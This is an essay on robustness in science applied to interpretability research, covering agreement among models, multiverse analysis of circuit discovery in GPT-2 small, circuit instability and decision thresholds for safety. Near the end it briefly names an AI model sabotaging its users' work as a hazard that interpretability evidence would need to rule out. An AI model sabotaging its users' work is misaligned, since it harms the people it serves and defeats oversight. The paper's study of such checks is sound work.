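Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, points out that scientists use "robustness" to mean several different things, and that an argument for trusting one kind may not apply to another. The most important distinction for interpretability is between the robustness of measurements and the robustness of models.

The standard example of agreement among measurements comes from the physicist Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century determined Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He used thirteen distinct methods and got closely matching values (Lloyd 2014, *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*). It would have been a remarkable coincidence for so many different methods to be wrong and still agree.

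Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why this argument works for measurements but not automatically for models. Suppose you step on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and they all read 300 pounds. Your weighing 300 pounds would explain all the readings. Otherwise, each scale would have to be broken in its own way and happen to show the same wrong number.

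A model's output has no similar connection to the world. If five population models with different false assumptions all predict that a pesticide will favor the prey, the truth of the prediction does not explain why they agree. We would need a further reason to think that each model is reliable on this question despite its false assumptions.

In most interpretability experiments, a real mechanism can affect the result, but the method can also introduce errors. An ablation, for example, changes the network and records its response. Getting from that response to an explanation takes further steps, such as averaging over prompts, choosing a cutoff and mapping activations onto the variables of an algorithm. If two teams take these steps in the same way, they may make the same errors, so their explanations could agree and still be wrong.

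Other comparisons in the field are between different models. If a hundred small transformers all place numbers on circles, that is good evidence about what training tends to produce, but it is not the same as measuring Llama a hundred times.

### Objections to relying on models that agree

In a 1993 critique of Levins, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pointed out that if at least one model in a set is true, anything that all the models imply is also true. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth if every model is false or if nobody knows whether any is true, and modelers are nearly always in this position because they idealize. Their models might agree because of "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world", a phrase quoted in *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023).

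Levins replied that robustness analysis was never meant to replace data. Modelers use observations to help choose the assumption that all the models share, and later to test the predictions. Even if the critique is right, agreement among false models might make a result more probable without guaranteeing it, because a model can be false in many respects but accurate in the ones that matter for a particular question.

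Defending that weaker claim requires explaining what makes the models independent. In 2010, the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni considered models that share a core of realistic causal assumptions but differ in the assumptions that make the mathematics manageable. They proposed that these models are independent in the sense that, once we take the truth of the result as given, learning what one model implies should not change our expectations about another.

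Harris argues that the shared core makes this impossible. Suppose you know that pesticides favor prey, but not why. You then learn that a model in which predators and prey limit each other predicts this effect. You will expect other models with the same core to predict it too, so the models are not independent. The scales are independent in this sense, because once you know your weight, one scale's reading doesn't help you predict the next. Harris also considers a weaker kind of independence and concludes that it fails in most, if not all, cases of model agreement. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), James Justus had already criticized attempts to treat agreeing models as varied evidence.

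Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, raise a different problem, which applies to measurements too. A physicist can model weights that slide on a frictionless surface and pull on each other with springs, then vary the stiffness of the springs to see which behavior stays the same. No result can support the assumption that there is no friction, because every model makes it, and the family of models is as credible after the test as before.

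This objection matters for circuits because most search methods assume that a fairly small set of components produces the behavior. If three such methods select the same heads, their agreement is evidence about which small set fits best. It isn't evidence that a small set produces the behavior, because none of the methods could have detected that components across the whole network each contribute a little.

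### Support from outside the agreement

Lloyd argues that agreement among climate models can serve as evidence. A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compared 58 simulations of the twentieth century from 14 models that include greenhouse gases, and all the models produced warming late in the century. But many climate models are variants of one another, so it would be a mistake to count these 14 as separate measurements.

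Lloyd's argument relies on three other kinds of evidence. Measured temperatures did rise, so the models agree on something that happened. Separate observations support the assumptions on which the models differ. The part that all the models share, which describes how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, has its own experimental support. Because the models agree, all this evidence supports a single causal claim, that greenhouse gases produced the warming. Lloyd does not offer this argument about the causes of past warming as a reason to trust forecasts.

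*Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* (Lehtinen, 2018) gives a more formal account of how agreement can help. Evidence can support a claim that does not predict it if the same theory implies both. For example, continental drift implies that the climate of any place has changed over time. It also implies that old lava on the ocean floor should be magnetized in different directions depending on when it cooled. Geologists found these differences, which supported continental drift and, through it, the claim about climate, even though that claim predicts nothing about lava.

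Agreement between models can support a result when those models have also succeeded elsewhere. If a new model implies the result, the evidence for that model's other successes becomes relevant to it. Agreement can also strengthen existing support by showing that the result comes from the well-supported core the models share, not from an assumption that modelers added for convenience.

The equivalent in interpretability would be an explanation that has already made correct predictions. Suppose one explanation in terms of attention heads and another in terms of features both imply that a certain part of a model copies names, and the feature explanation has also correctly predicted which unusual sentences the model gets wrong. Those correct predictions give some support to the claim about copying. If neither explanation has predicted anything beyond the behavior it was built to explain, there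 is little outside evidence for what they agree on. Houkes and colleagues argue more generally that having more frameworks is not valuable in itself, because whether they share a hidden assumption is an empirical question.

### Each new method should rule something out

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that definitions based on statistical independence miss the kind of variety that matters. On this view, a new method is valuable when it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far.

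The motion of tiny particles in water is an example. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling under a microscope. The cause might have been currents in the water or some sexual drive in the pollen. In the early twentieth century, Albert Einstein proposed that water molecules were hitting the grains at random. Repeating the experiment with pollen from another plant would not have helped decide between these explanations, but inorganic particles also jiggled, which ruled out a sexual drive.

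In symbols, let *H* be the explanation that we want to test, *H*′ a rival, *E* the results so far and *R* the new result. The new method is useful if

Pr(*R* | *H*, *E*) is close to 1 and Pr(*R* | *H*′, *E*) is close to 0.

Suppose that molecules and a sexual drive each have a probability of 0.4 of being the explanation, and currents have 0.2. Seeing inorganic particles jiggle rules out the sexual drive and raises the probability of molecules to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. It also raises the probability of currents to 0.33, and ruling them out takes another experiment.

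In *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, Winsberg (2021) thinks this explanatory view is also the best account of varied evidence about the climate. In an earlier book, Winsberg imagined a simulation in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by more than 2°C. That result might be an artifact of how the simulation handles clouds, which are too small for it to represent directly. If a simulation with a different rule for clouds gives the same result, that rival explanation seems to fail.

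Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the view cannot cover cases like this. The molecules would explain what people saw in Brown's experiment, but the real climate does not explain a simulation's output. We would have to suppose that the planet will warm by more than 2°C and that both simulations are reliable guides to this, for reasons other than luck. Harris objects that if the difference between the cloud rules matters, at most one simulation can be reliable in this sense, so the supposition is false. If it does not matter, the simulations were bound to agree, so no rival explanation ever predicted disagreement. Harris adds that scientists who don't know whether the difference matters are no better off, because they still face one of these two problems.

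The last step is open to question. Scientists who are unsure whether the cloud rules matter give some probability to each possibility. The simulations can disagree only if the rules matter, so agreement should make scientists more confident that the warming does not come from one particular cloud rule. Whether it should also make them more confident about the real climate depends on how far they trust the parts that the simulations share. Houkes and Vaesen's objection applies here.

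Harris offers a different reason to value agreement among models. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of the ten people in a room saw a murder and that the rest will guess. If all ten independently name the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect, even if the detective never learns who the witness is. Applied to models, the argument works only if at least one of them is correct. This condition wasn't met when researchers were choosing between the Clock and the Pizza for networks that had learned a torus, because neither explanation was correct.

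### How much three agreeing methods are worth

A small calculation shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network is equally likely to have a certain mechanism or not. Each of three methods reports the mechanism with probability 0.8 if it is there and 0.3 if it is not. All three report it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the mechanism is there is now

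*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₀),

where *p*₁ is the chance that all three would report the mechanism if it were there and *p*₀ is the chance that all three would report it if it were not. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal.

If the methods err independently, *p*₁ is 0.8³ = 0.512 and *p*₀ is 0.3³ = 0.027, which gives 0.95. Suppose instead that, half the time, an artifact makes all three methods return the same verdict, which is as reliable as that of a single method. Then *p*₁ is (0.8 + 0.512)/2 = 0.656 and *p*₀ is (0.3 + 0.027)/2 ≈ 0.164.

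| How the methods are related | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Probability of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Copy one verdict half the time | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.80 |
| Always copy one verdict | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.73 |
| Half the time, all report the mechanism whether or not it is there | 0.756 | 0.514 | 0.60 |

Agreement between two independent methods would raise the probability to 0.88, so it is better evidence than agreement among three methods that copy one another half the time. The last row is closest to the group selection models, whose shared assumptions pushed them all toward the same answer. If the artifact in that row were always present, agreement would leave the probability at 0.5.

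Adding more methods does not solve the problem. If ten methods copy one verdict half the time, their unanimous agreement makes the probability that the mechanism is real only 0.75, which is lower than with three methods. Ten independent methods would all detect a real mechanism only 11% of the time, so when all ten report it, their verdicts are probably copied.

If eight of the ten report the mechanism and two do not, the probability is above 0.99. The split rules out the artifact, which would have made all ten agree, and eight independent reports against two are strong evidence. This result assumes perfect copying, and real artifacts are less consistent. Still, a researcher should be suspicious when several error-prone methods never disagree.

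The calculation also requires knowing the rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and how often the methods copy one another. For most interpretability methods, nobody has measured these numbers on networks like the one under study.

### What interpretability methods share

Two methods with different names can have most of their ingredients in common. The table lists five that often overlap.

| Shared ingredient | How it could produce false agreement | A method that does not share it |
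|---|---|---|
| Prompts | If the answer is always the first name, a circuit that picks the first name looks correct | Reverse the order of the names, or use ordinary text |
| Ablation | Setting components to zero removes a constant signal that later layers need | Use values from an input with a different answer |
| Gradient approximation | A component looks irrelevant if its effect has leveled off | Patch the component directly |
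| Learned dictionary | Every analysis of the features misses whatever the dictionary left out | Train a new dictionary of another size, or intervene on the original activations |
| Annotators | The same person or language model labels both sets of features and expects the same algorithm | Have someone who does not know the hypothesis label them, then test the labels on new text |

Researchers also share ideas about which algorithms are possible, and changing the prompts or the ablation does not add new algorithms to the ones they consider.

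An element shared by two explanations, such as a method, weakens their agreement only if it could have produced the result. Yavuz zeroed the same neurons on new capital-city questions, and the result ruled out that the neurons mattered only for the original questions. Because this test also used zeroing, it could not rule out that zeroing itself caused the damage. The test with swapped values was more informative because it did not rely on zeroing.

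### Choosing a second method that could have disagreed

The following procedure combines Schupbach's idea of ruling out rivals with Wimsatt's warning about hidden dependence.

1. State the claim, then write down the most plausible way in which the first result could be wrong. "These heads carry the name" might have the rival "these heads provide a constant signal, and removing it disrupts the model".
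2. List the ingredients of the first method and mark the ones that the rival depends on. In this example, the suspect is the use of zeros.
3. Choose a second method that lacks the suspect ingredient, and write down what the claim and the rival each predict for it. If they predict the same result, choose another method.
4. Run both methods on networks or tasks where the answer is already known, to check that the second method can detect the mechanism and can also fail to find it.
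5. Run the second method on the case in dispute. If it agrees with the first, go back to the most plausible rival that remains.

Step 4 can also test whether the two methods are independent. Suppose each wrongly reports a mechanism in 30% of control networks, which don't have it. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong about the same network in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cases. If one method's verdict duplicates the other's half the time and is independent otherwise, the figure rises to about 20%, and if it always does, to 30%. With 100 control networks, the expected counts are 9, 20 and 30, which are far enough apart to distinguish independent methods from heavily dependent ones. With 20, they are about 2, 4 and 6, and chance variation could easily hide the difference.

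Suitable controls exist for small networks, such as the transformers that Sun and Toneva built with known algorithms. For a large language model, researchers can use copies with random weights or an unrelated task. These controls are less satisfactory because two methods might make different errors on a random network but the same error on a trained one.

The second method must also be able to produce a different result. Houkes and Vaesen note that agreement sometimes serves to calibrate a new technique. For example, ecologists simulating predators and prey as individual animals would discard a simulation that did not show the Volterra principle and build a better one. This is a sensible way to develop a simulation, but the final version's agreement with the principle is not new evidence for it. The same is true if a team adjusts a new search method until it recovers the published Mary-and-John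 circuit. The method's results on tasks not used in the adjustment could still be good evidence.

### When methods keep disagreeing

A mechanism may still exist even if disagreement remains after these checks. In the example with three methods, two reports in favor and one against raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a single favorable report.

The meaning of the disagreement depends on the assumption behind it. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni distinguish assumptions that modelers make only for mathematical convenience from assumptions that leave out a real causal factor. If a result disappears when someone changes a convenient assumption, it was probably an artifact. If it disappears when someone adds a causal factor, they may have found a condition under which the mechanism stops working. For example, a circuit that appears with one gradient approximation but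 not with direct patching is probably an artifact of the approximation. If a circuit works for two names but not for three, adding the third name may be such a condition, and the original claim can stand if it is limited to two names.

Disagreement can therefore be as informative as agreement. Houkes and colleagues describe computer simulations of how communication among scientists affects their research. Several simulations supported the same conclusion, but one built on a different framework did not. By comparing them, the researchers identified which assumptions caused the difference and which kinds of research the earlier conclusion applied to.

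Wimsatt makes a similar point about instruments. If two instruments measure the same thing but give different readings, at least one reading must partly reflect the instrument. Finding out how the instrument affected the reading can improve both the instruments and the estimate. This works only if both instruments measure the same thing, so it is worth checking again that the two methods concern the same behavior, contrast and inputs.

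Two methods often disagree about a detailed claim but agree on a coarser one. They might select different heads for the Mary-and-John task and still agree that the model suppresses the repeated name. Both methods then support the coarser claim, provided it still rules something out. Researchers can measure how detailed a claim can be before the choice of method changes it.

Insisting on agreement can also hide something real. Wimsatt recalls how scientists sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which averaged out random noise and left the steady features. The procedure also erased Mars's moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each image. The scientists recovered it because they knew it was there and could adjust the program to find it. A mechanism that a model carries out in different heads on different prompts could disappear in the same way if researchers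 keep only the heads that every method selects on average. To avoid this, they can compare the methods one prompt at a time before averaging. If two methods pick out the same heads on each prompt, they agree about the mechanism even if those heads change from prompt to prompt.

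## Measuring whether a claim survives changes of method

Trying a second method tests an explanation only once. Any method involves many smaller choices, such as how to ablate a component, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit to accept, and a researcher could reasonably have made most of them differently. Seven choices with a few options each give thousands of possible analyses. A researcher can run them all and count how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists developed this approach, known as multiverse analysis, after finding that researchers could present almost anything as statistically significant by choosing how to analyze their data and not reporting the alternatives they tried.

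### The procedure

A specification is a complete set of choices that produces one result. A researcher can measure how much a claim depends on those choices in five steps.

1. Write down the claim and its alternatives. "GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task mainly in its early layers" has the alternatives "middle layers" and "late layers".
2. List the choices in the analysis and the defensible options for each.
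3. Run every specification in the resulting grid, or a random sample of them.
4. Turn each result into one of the claims by a rule fixed in advance. The rule might find which third of the model contains most of the circuit's components.
5. Apply the same rule to random circuits of the same sizes.

The rule in step 4 should be a short program, because a person or a language model might label the same circuit differently at different times, and that inconsistency would look like disagreement between specifications.

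Two numbers summarize the results. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that lead to the most common claim. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims. If there are *N* specifications and *n*ᵢ of them lead to claim *i*,

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Suppose six of ten specifications point to the early layers, three to the late layers and one to the middle layers. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The modal share is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence. If the split were six to four, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would be 0.53.

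A low flip rate means little if chance would produce it too. In a large grid, the flip rate is about 0.5 when two claims are equally common and about 0.89 when nine are, so vague claims tend to look more stable than detailed ones. The random circuits in step 5 show what to expect by chance. Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline. If two random circuits each contain half of a model's components, about a third of the components in at least one circuit will be in both.

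Both numbers also depend on which options are in the grid. If someone added 20 near-copies of the specifications that pointed to the early layers, the split would become 26, 3 and 1, and the modal share would rise to 0.87. The options should therefore be different enough that they could give different results.

Running a full grid on a large model may take too much compute, but a random sample of specifications is often enough. If about 90% of the specifications give the same result, a sample of 200 can estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

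### Thousands of specifications for one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) carried out this procedure for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to find out whether two competent analysts would describe the model the same way in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

The grid varied seven choices: the quantity used to score edges, the type of ablation, the altered sentences that supply replacement values, the metric for judging a circuit, the cutoff for accepting one, the version of the prompts, and the random sample of sentences. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring options crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the cutoff.

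The other 7,561 specifications each led to a claim about which layers dominate the circuit and how many components it involves. The table shows how often each claim occurred.

| Dominant layers | Few components | Moderate number | Many components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The modal share was 41.1% and the flip rate was 73.2%. Almost half of the specifications attributed the behavior to the early layers, and almost as many to the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges.

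Mahale then tested whether agreeing on one choice would solve the problem. When every specification used the same metric, the flip rate fell to 59.4%. Standardizing any of the other choices left it between 70% and 73%, and the sample of sentences mattered least.

More than three-quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4% come from one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses when researchers remove the circuit. This is because comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of 3,960 circuits, while the other three metrics rejected 63 to 78%. The 59.4% is therefore weak evidence of how stable claims are under the other metrics.

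Circuit size made a much bigger difference. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the claim, leaving only layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set in advance for calling a claim unstable.

The comparison with random circuits also depended on size. At fixed sizes, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the claim that includes both layers and size. Over the whole grid, random circuits had the lower flip rate (67.7% against 73.2%), but a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, so all such circuits lead to the same claim.

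| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The fixed-size average makes the claims look more stable than they are because it includes thousands of circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same claim. Without them, the flip rate is about 45%. For circuits of up to 200 edges, where random circuits can still differ from one another, the flip rate is about 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. The search therefore finds some real information about where the computation happens, but not enough for two analysts to agree.

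### An acceptance criterion and its limits

Mahale proposes accepting a claim at tolerance α if its modal share is at least 1 − α. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% therefore require modal shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The claim's modal share was 41.1%, too low for all three. Five other versions of the claim, with different wording and levels of detail, also fell short at every tolerance. The vaguest version allowed only two possible statements, and its modal share was 72.9%.

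The criterion spares a regulator from deciding which ablation or metric is correct, but it measures only agreement between specifications. A claim could pass because every specification shares a flaw, and a standard that fixed all seven choices would reduce the flip rate to zero without making the claim more likely to be true.

The numbers come from one model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. Over half of the specifications produced no circuit, and this happened more often with some metrics than others, so the results also cover a different mix of metrics from the original design.

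More seriously, many of the accepted circuits cannot do the task. The smallest ones got only about 51% of the sentences right, about the same as guessing between the two names. A third of the specifications that led to a claim produced circuits with ten edges, and these account for nearly nine-tenths of the disagreements between circuits of the same size. A stricter acceptance rule might have excluded these circuits. However, circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges disagreed just as often, so the instability does not come only from circuits that fail at the task.

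### Different circuits, same computation

A flip would matter less if the conflicting circuits were different routes through one computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. For each model, they drew three samples in each of these five conditions and extracted a circuit from every sample, for 75 circuits in total.

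In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different conditions shared 37% of their edges on average, only slightly less than the 39% shared by two circuits from the same condition. The low overlap between conditions therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The circuits also did the same job. Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added edges that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. They also swapped activations between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as it did for swaps within a band. They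 call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialized but behave alike.

These results would mean little if the tests could not detect real specialization, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. They kept six models in which separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

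Mahale considers phantom specialization the strongest objection to the grid and answers it by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits can agree that often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

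That conclusion is too strong. Suppose two circuits carry out the same computation, but each gets 5% of sentences wrong because small inaccuracies change the result when two options are nearly tied. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of sentences, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero between circuits from the same frequency band, although those circuits worked almost equally well on one another's data. It would be more informative to test whether edges from one circuit help another, or to swap activations, but Mahale did neither.

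We also can't assume that the grid's circuits share a computation. The circuits in the copying study all came from one search method, and most kept over 80% of the model's accuracy, but many of the grid's circuits performed no better than guessing.

Even if the grid's circuits did share a computation, claims about layers would still be doubtful. If the early-layer and late-layer circuits both belong to one computation that runs through the whole model, neither circuit's position shows where the model does the task. Phantom specialization is therefore a reason to trust claims about what a circuit computes more than claims about where it is.

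### Noisy scores and mixed templates

Part of the instability comes from variation in edge scores, before anyone selects a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average, and with a common gradient approximation it was often larger than the average. A search that averages such scores and keeps the top-ranked edges often has to choose between edges whose averages are hard to tell apart.

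They then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their edges. The overlap was about 80% when they used fresh examples or paraphrased the prompts. The difference may arise because a resampled dataset repeats some examples and leaves out over a third of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh one.

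Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same search method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, although each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 20% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid. Some instability is noise, which more data or better approximations could reduce.

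In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation between circuits found from different samples by changing how integrated gradients are calculated. A common version averages the slope of the output with respect to an activation while the input changes in even steps, and treats the activation as if it also changed evenly. Suppose the activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where the slope is 0. The average slope is 1/2, so the estimate is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, but the output actually rises by 3. The new method weights each slope by how far the activation moved at that step, which gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. With this method, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more.

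A second cause of instability, which better scores cannot remove, is that datasets mix several sentence templates. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A circuit averaged over both groups therefore changes when the proportions of the templates change.

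They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic, because all of those templates fell into just two groups. If the number of groups stays small as templates are added, researchers could describe each group separately.

The evidence is also mostly about structure, so phantom specialization remains possible. Wu and colleagues do give one example of a difference in function. They patched a circuit found on another sentence that was meant to make plural verbs more likely, and it made singular verbs more likely instead. To establish that the groups work differently, someone would have to test each group's circuits on the other group.

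Mahale's grid included only two versions of the prompts, and standardizing them barely changed the flip rate. Wording might have mattered more with more varied templates.

### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same extracted circuits if they compare them in different ways. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero, and asked whether the two used the same circuit.

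The ten top-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped by 67%. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in a fixed order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 3%. Groups of connections overlapped by 16%, almost the same as a random baseline of 15.5%. The same extracted circuits could therefore support either the claim that the models share most of their important heads or the claim that they share no more than chance would predict.

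Baselines also mattered for judging whether repeated searches gave stable results. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same model more than once, the groups of connections overlapped by 78 to 80%. That was only slightly more than the 75 to 77% overlap between random selections of the same size at 75% sparsity.

"Keeping a circuit" can also mean either keeping only the selected edges or keeping every outgoing connection from any component that has a selected edge. In the copying study, the second option raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. Evidence that the components are enough therefore does not establish that the selected connections alone are enough.

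*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar split between metrics. It covers 12 circuits, found for two tasks in each of several model families. Measuring each circuit's effect by patching gave scores of at least 0.91, but setting everything outside the circuit to zero gave scores from 0.24 to 1.00. The choice of components was fairly stable, with 80 to 92% overlap across random seeds. The evidence that those components matter is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they can do the task alone.

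### Claims that held up

In these studies, claims about what a set of connections can do were more stable than claims about which connections belong to it. Makou and colleagues kept the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all conditions and the full circuit. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since in Pythia-1.4B the connections that met this requirement recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy on their own.

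The results also supported the algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed, in which models copy by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and attending to the word after it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with this attention pattern were in the part that the conditions shared. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found circuits with different edges that worked on one another's inputs.

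Some comparisons between models survived only certain changes of method. Sheng and Fu started reinforcement learning from three kinds of pretrained model and ranked the resulting models by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. For one type of circuit, it changed when they lowered the permitted loss from 0.08 to 0.04, so a claim about that ranking has to state the permitted loss.

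A claim about what an intervention does can also survive when the circuit is not unique. In one model, Sheng and Fu removed components that were in the circuits for proofs with several rules but not in those for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the proof, but stayed above 99% on the single-rule proofs. This supports the claim that removing these components mainly affects combining rules, whether or not other components could do the same job.

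No one has tested these claims across a grid as wide as Mahale's. The researchers varied one or a few choices at a time, which showed that the claims survive some changes but left their flip rates unknown.

### What to report when a claim flips

When a claim flips, a researcher should first find which methodological choice is responsible by standardizing each choice in turn and recalculating the flip rate. The next step depends on the kind of choice.

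If a claim holds only for some inputs, it is often best to include that condition in the claim. "On sentences with this template, the model uses these heads" is narrower than the original claim, but a reader can tell whether a new sentence fits the condition. Claims that hold only for one metric or ablation are harder to use. "These heads matter when we set the others to zero" describes an experiment, but it may not describe the intact model.

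If the claim depends on a technical approximation, researchers can check whether one option is worse. Makou and colleagues compared two ways of finding circuits of the same size. In the four larger models, circuits from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for circuits from a slower method that tests edges by patching. A grid that includes both as equally defensible options for this task will exaggerate how much careful researchers disagree. Removing an option is reasonable if it fails such a check, but not if it merely leads to an unwelcome claim.

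A condition chosen after seeing the results needs a new test. Suppose a grid has 22 groups of five specifications, and a fair coin toss decides which of two claims each specification supports. Each group has a 1/16 chance of being unanimous, and there is a 76% chance that at least one group will be. A researcher who searches for a stable group will usually find one, even though the results are random. They can check whether a group's stability is real by rerunning its specifications on new sentences or another model.

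A weaker claim may survive when the original does not, but it still has to rule something out. In Mahale's grid, leaving the number of components out of the claim reduces the flip rate only to 57.3%, because "early" and "late" still contradict each other. "The circuit is mainly in the early or late layers" fits 91.5% of the specifications and would pass at a tolerance of 10%, but it excludes only the middle layers, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

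If contradictory claims are both common and neither adding a condition nor weakening the claim resolves the conflict, the researcher should make no claim about the mechanism and publish the distribution of results. For GPT-2 small, the researcher would report that 48% of the specifications pointed to the early layers and 44% to the late layers. Other researchers also need to know how many specifications failed under each option, how the analysis broke ties, and which random baseline it used. When a researcher has only enough computing power for one search method, Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the data at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%. They call this threshold tentative, and it works only alongside a random baseline, because random selections in the proof study also came close to 80%.

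## When a robust result is enough for a safety decision

A tolerance of 5% may be strict enough for a claim about which layers of GPT-2 determine the name it outputs, because an error would harm nobody, but it could be far too loose for a claim that a model will never sabotage its users' work.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

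Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability is itself a judgment that could be wrong. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas added that the problem begins earlier, when researchers classify their data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which growths in rats' livers were tumors. Counting borderline growths as tumors causes more false alarms but misses fewer dangers. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they set the cutoff for including a component in a circuit.

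### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a model has some hazard. Suppose that a missed hazard costs *M*, a needless delay costs *D*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Deploying the model then has an expected cost of *pM*, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Deploying is better when *pM* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *M*).

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, delaying is better whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1%. Someone who is 95% confident that the model is safe should therefore still delay. If *D* is the harm from a needless delay, the expected harm is 0.05 × 99*D* = 4.95*D* from deploying and 0.95*D* from delaying.

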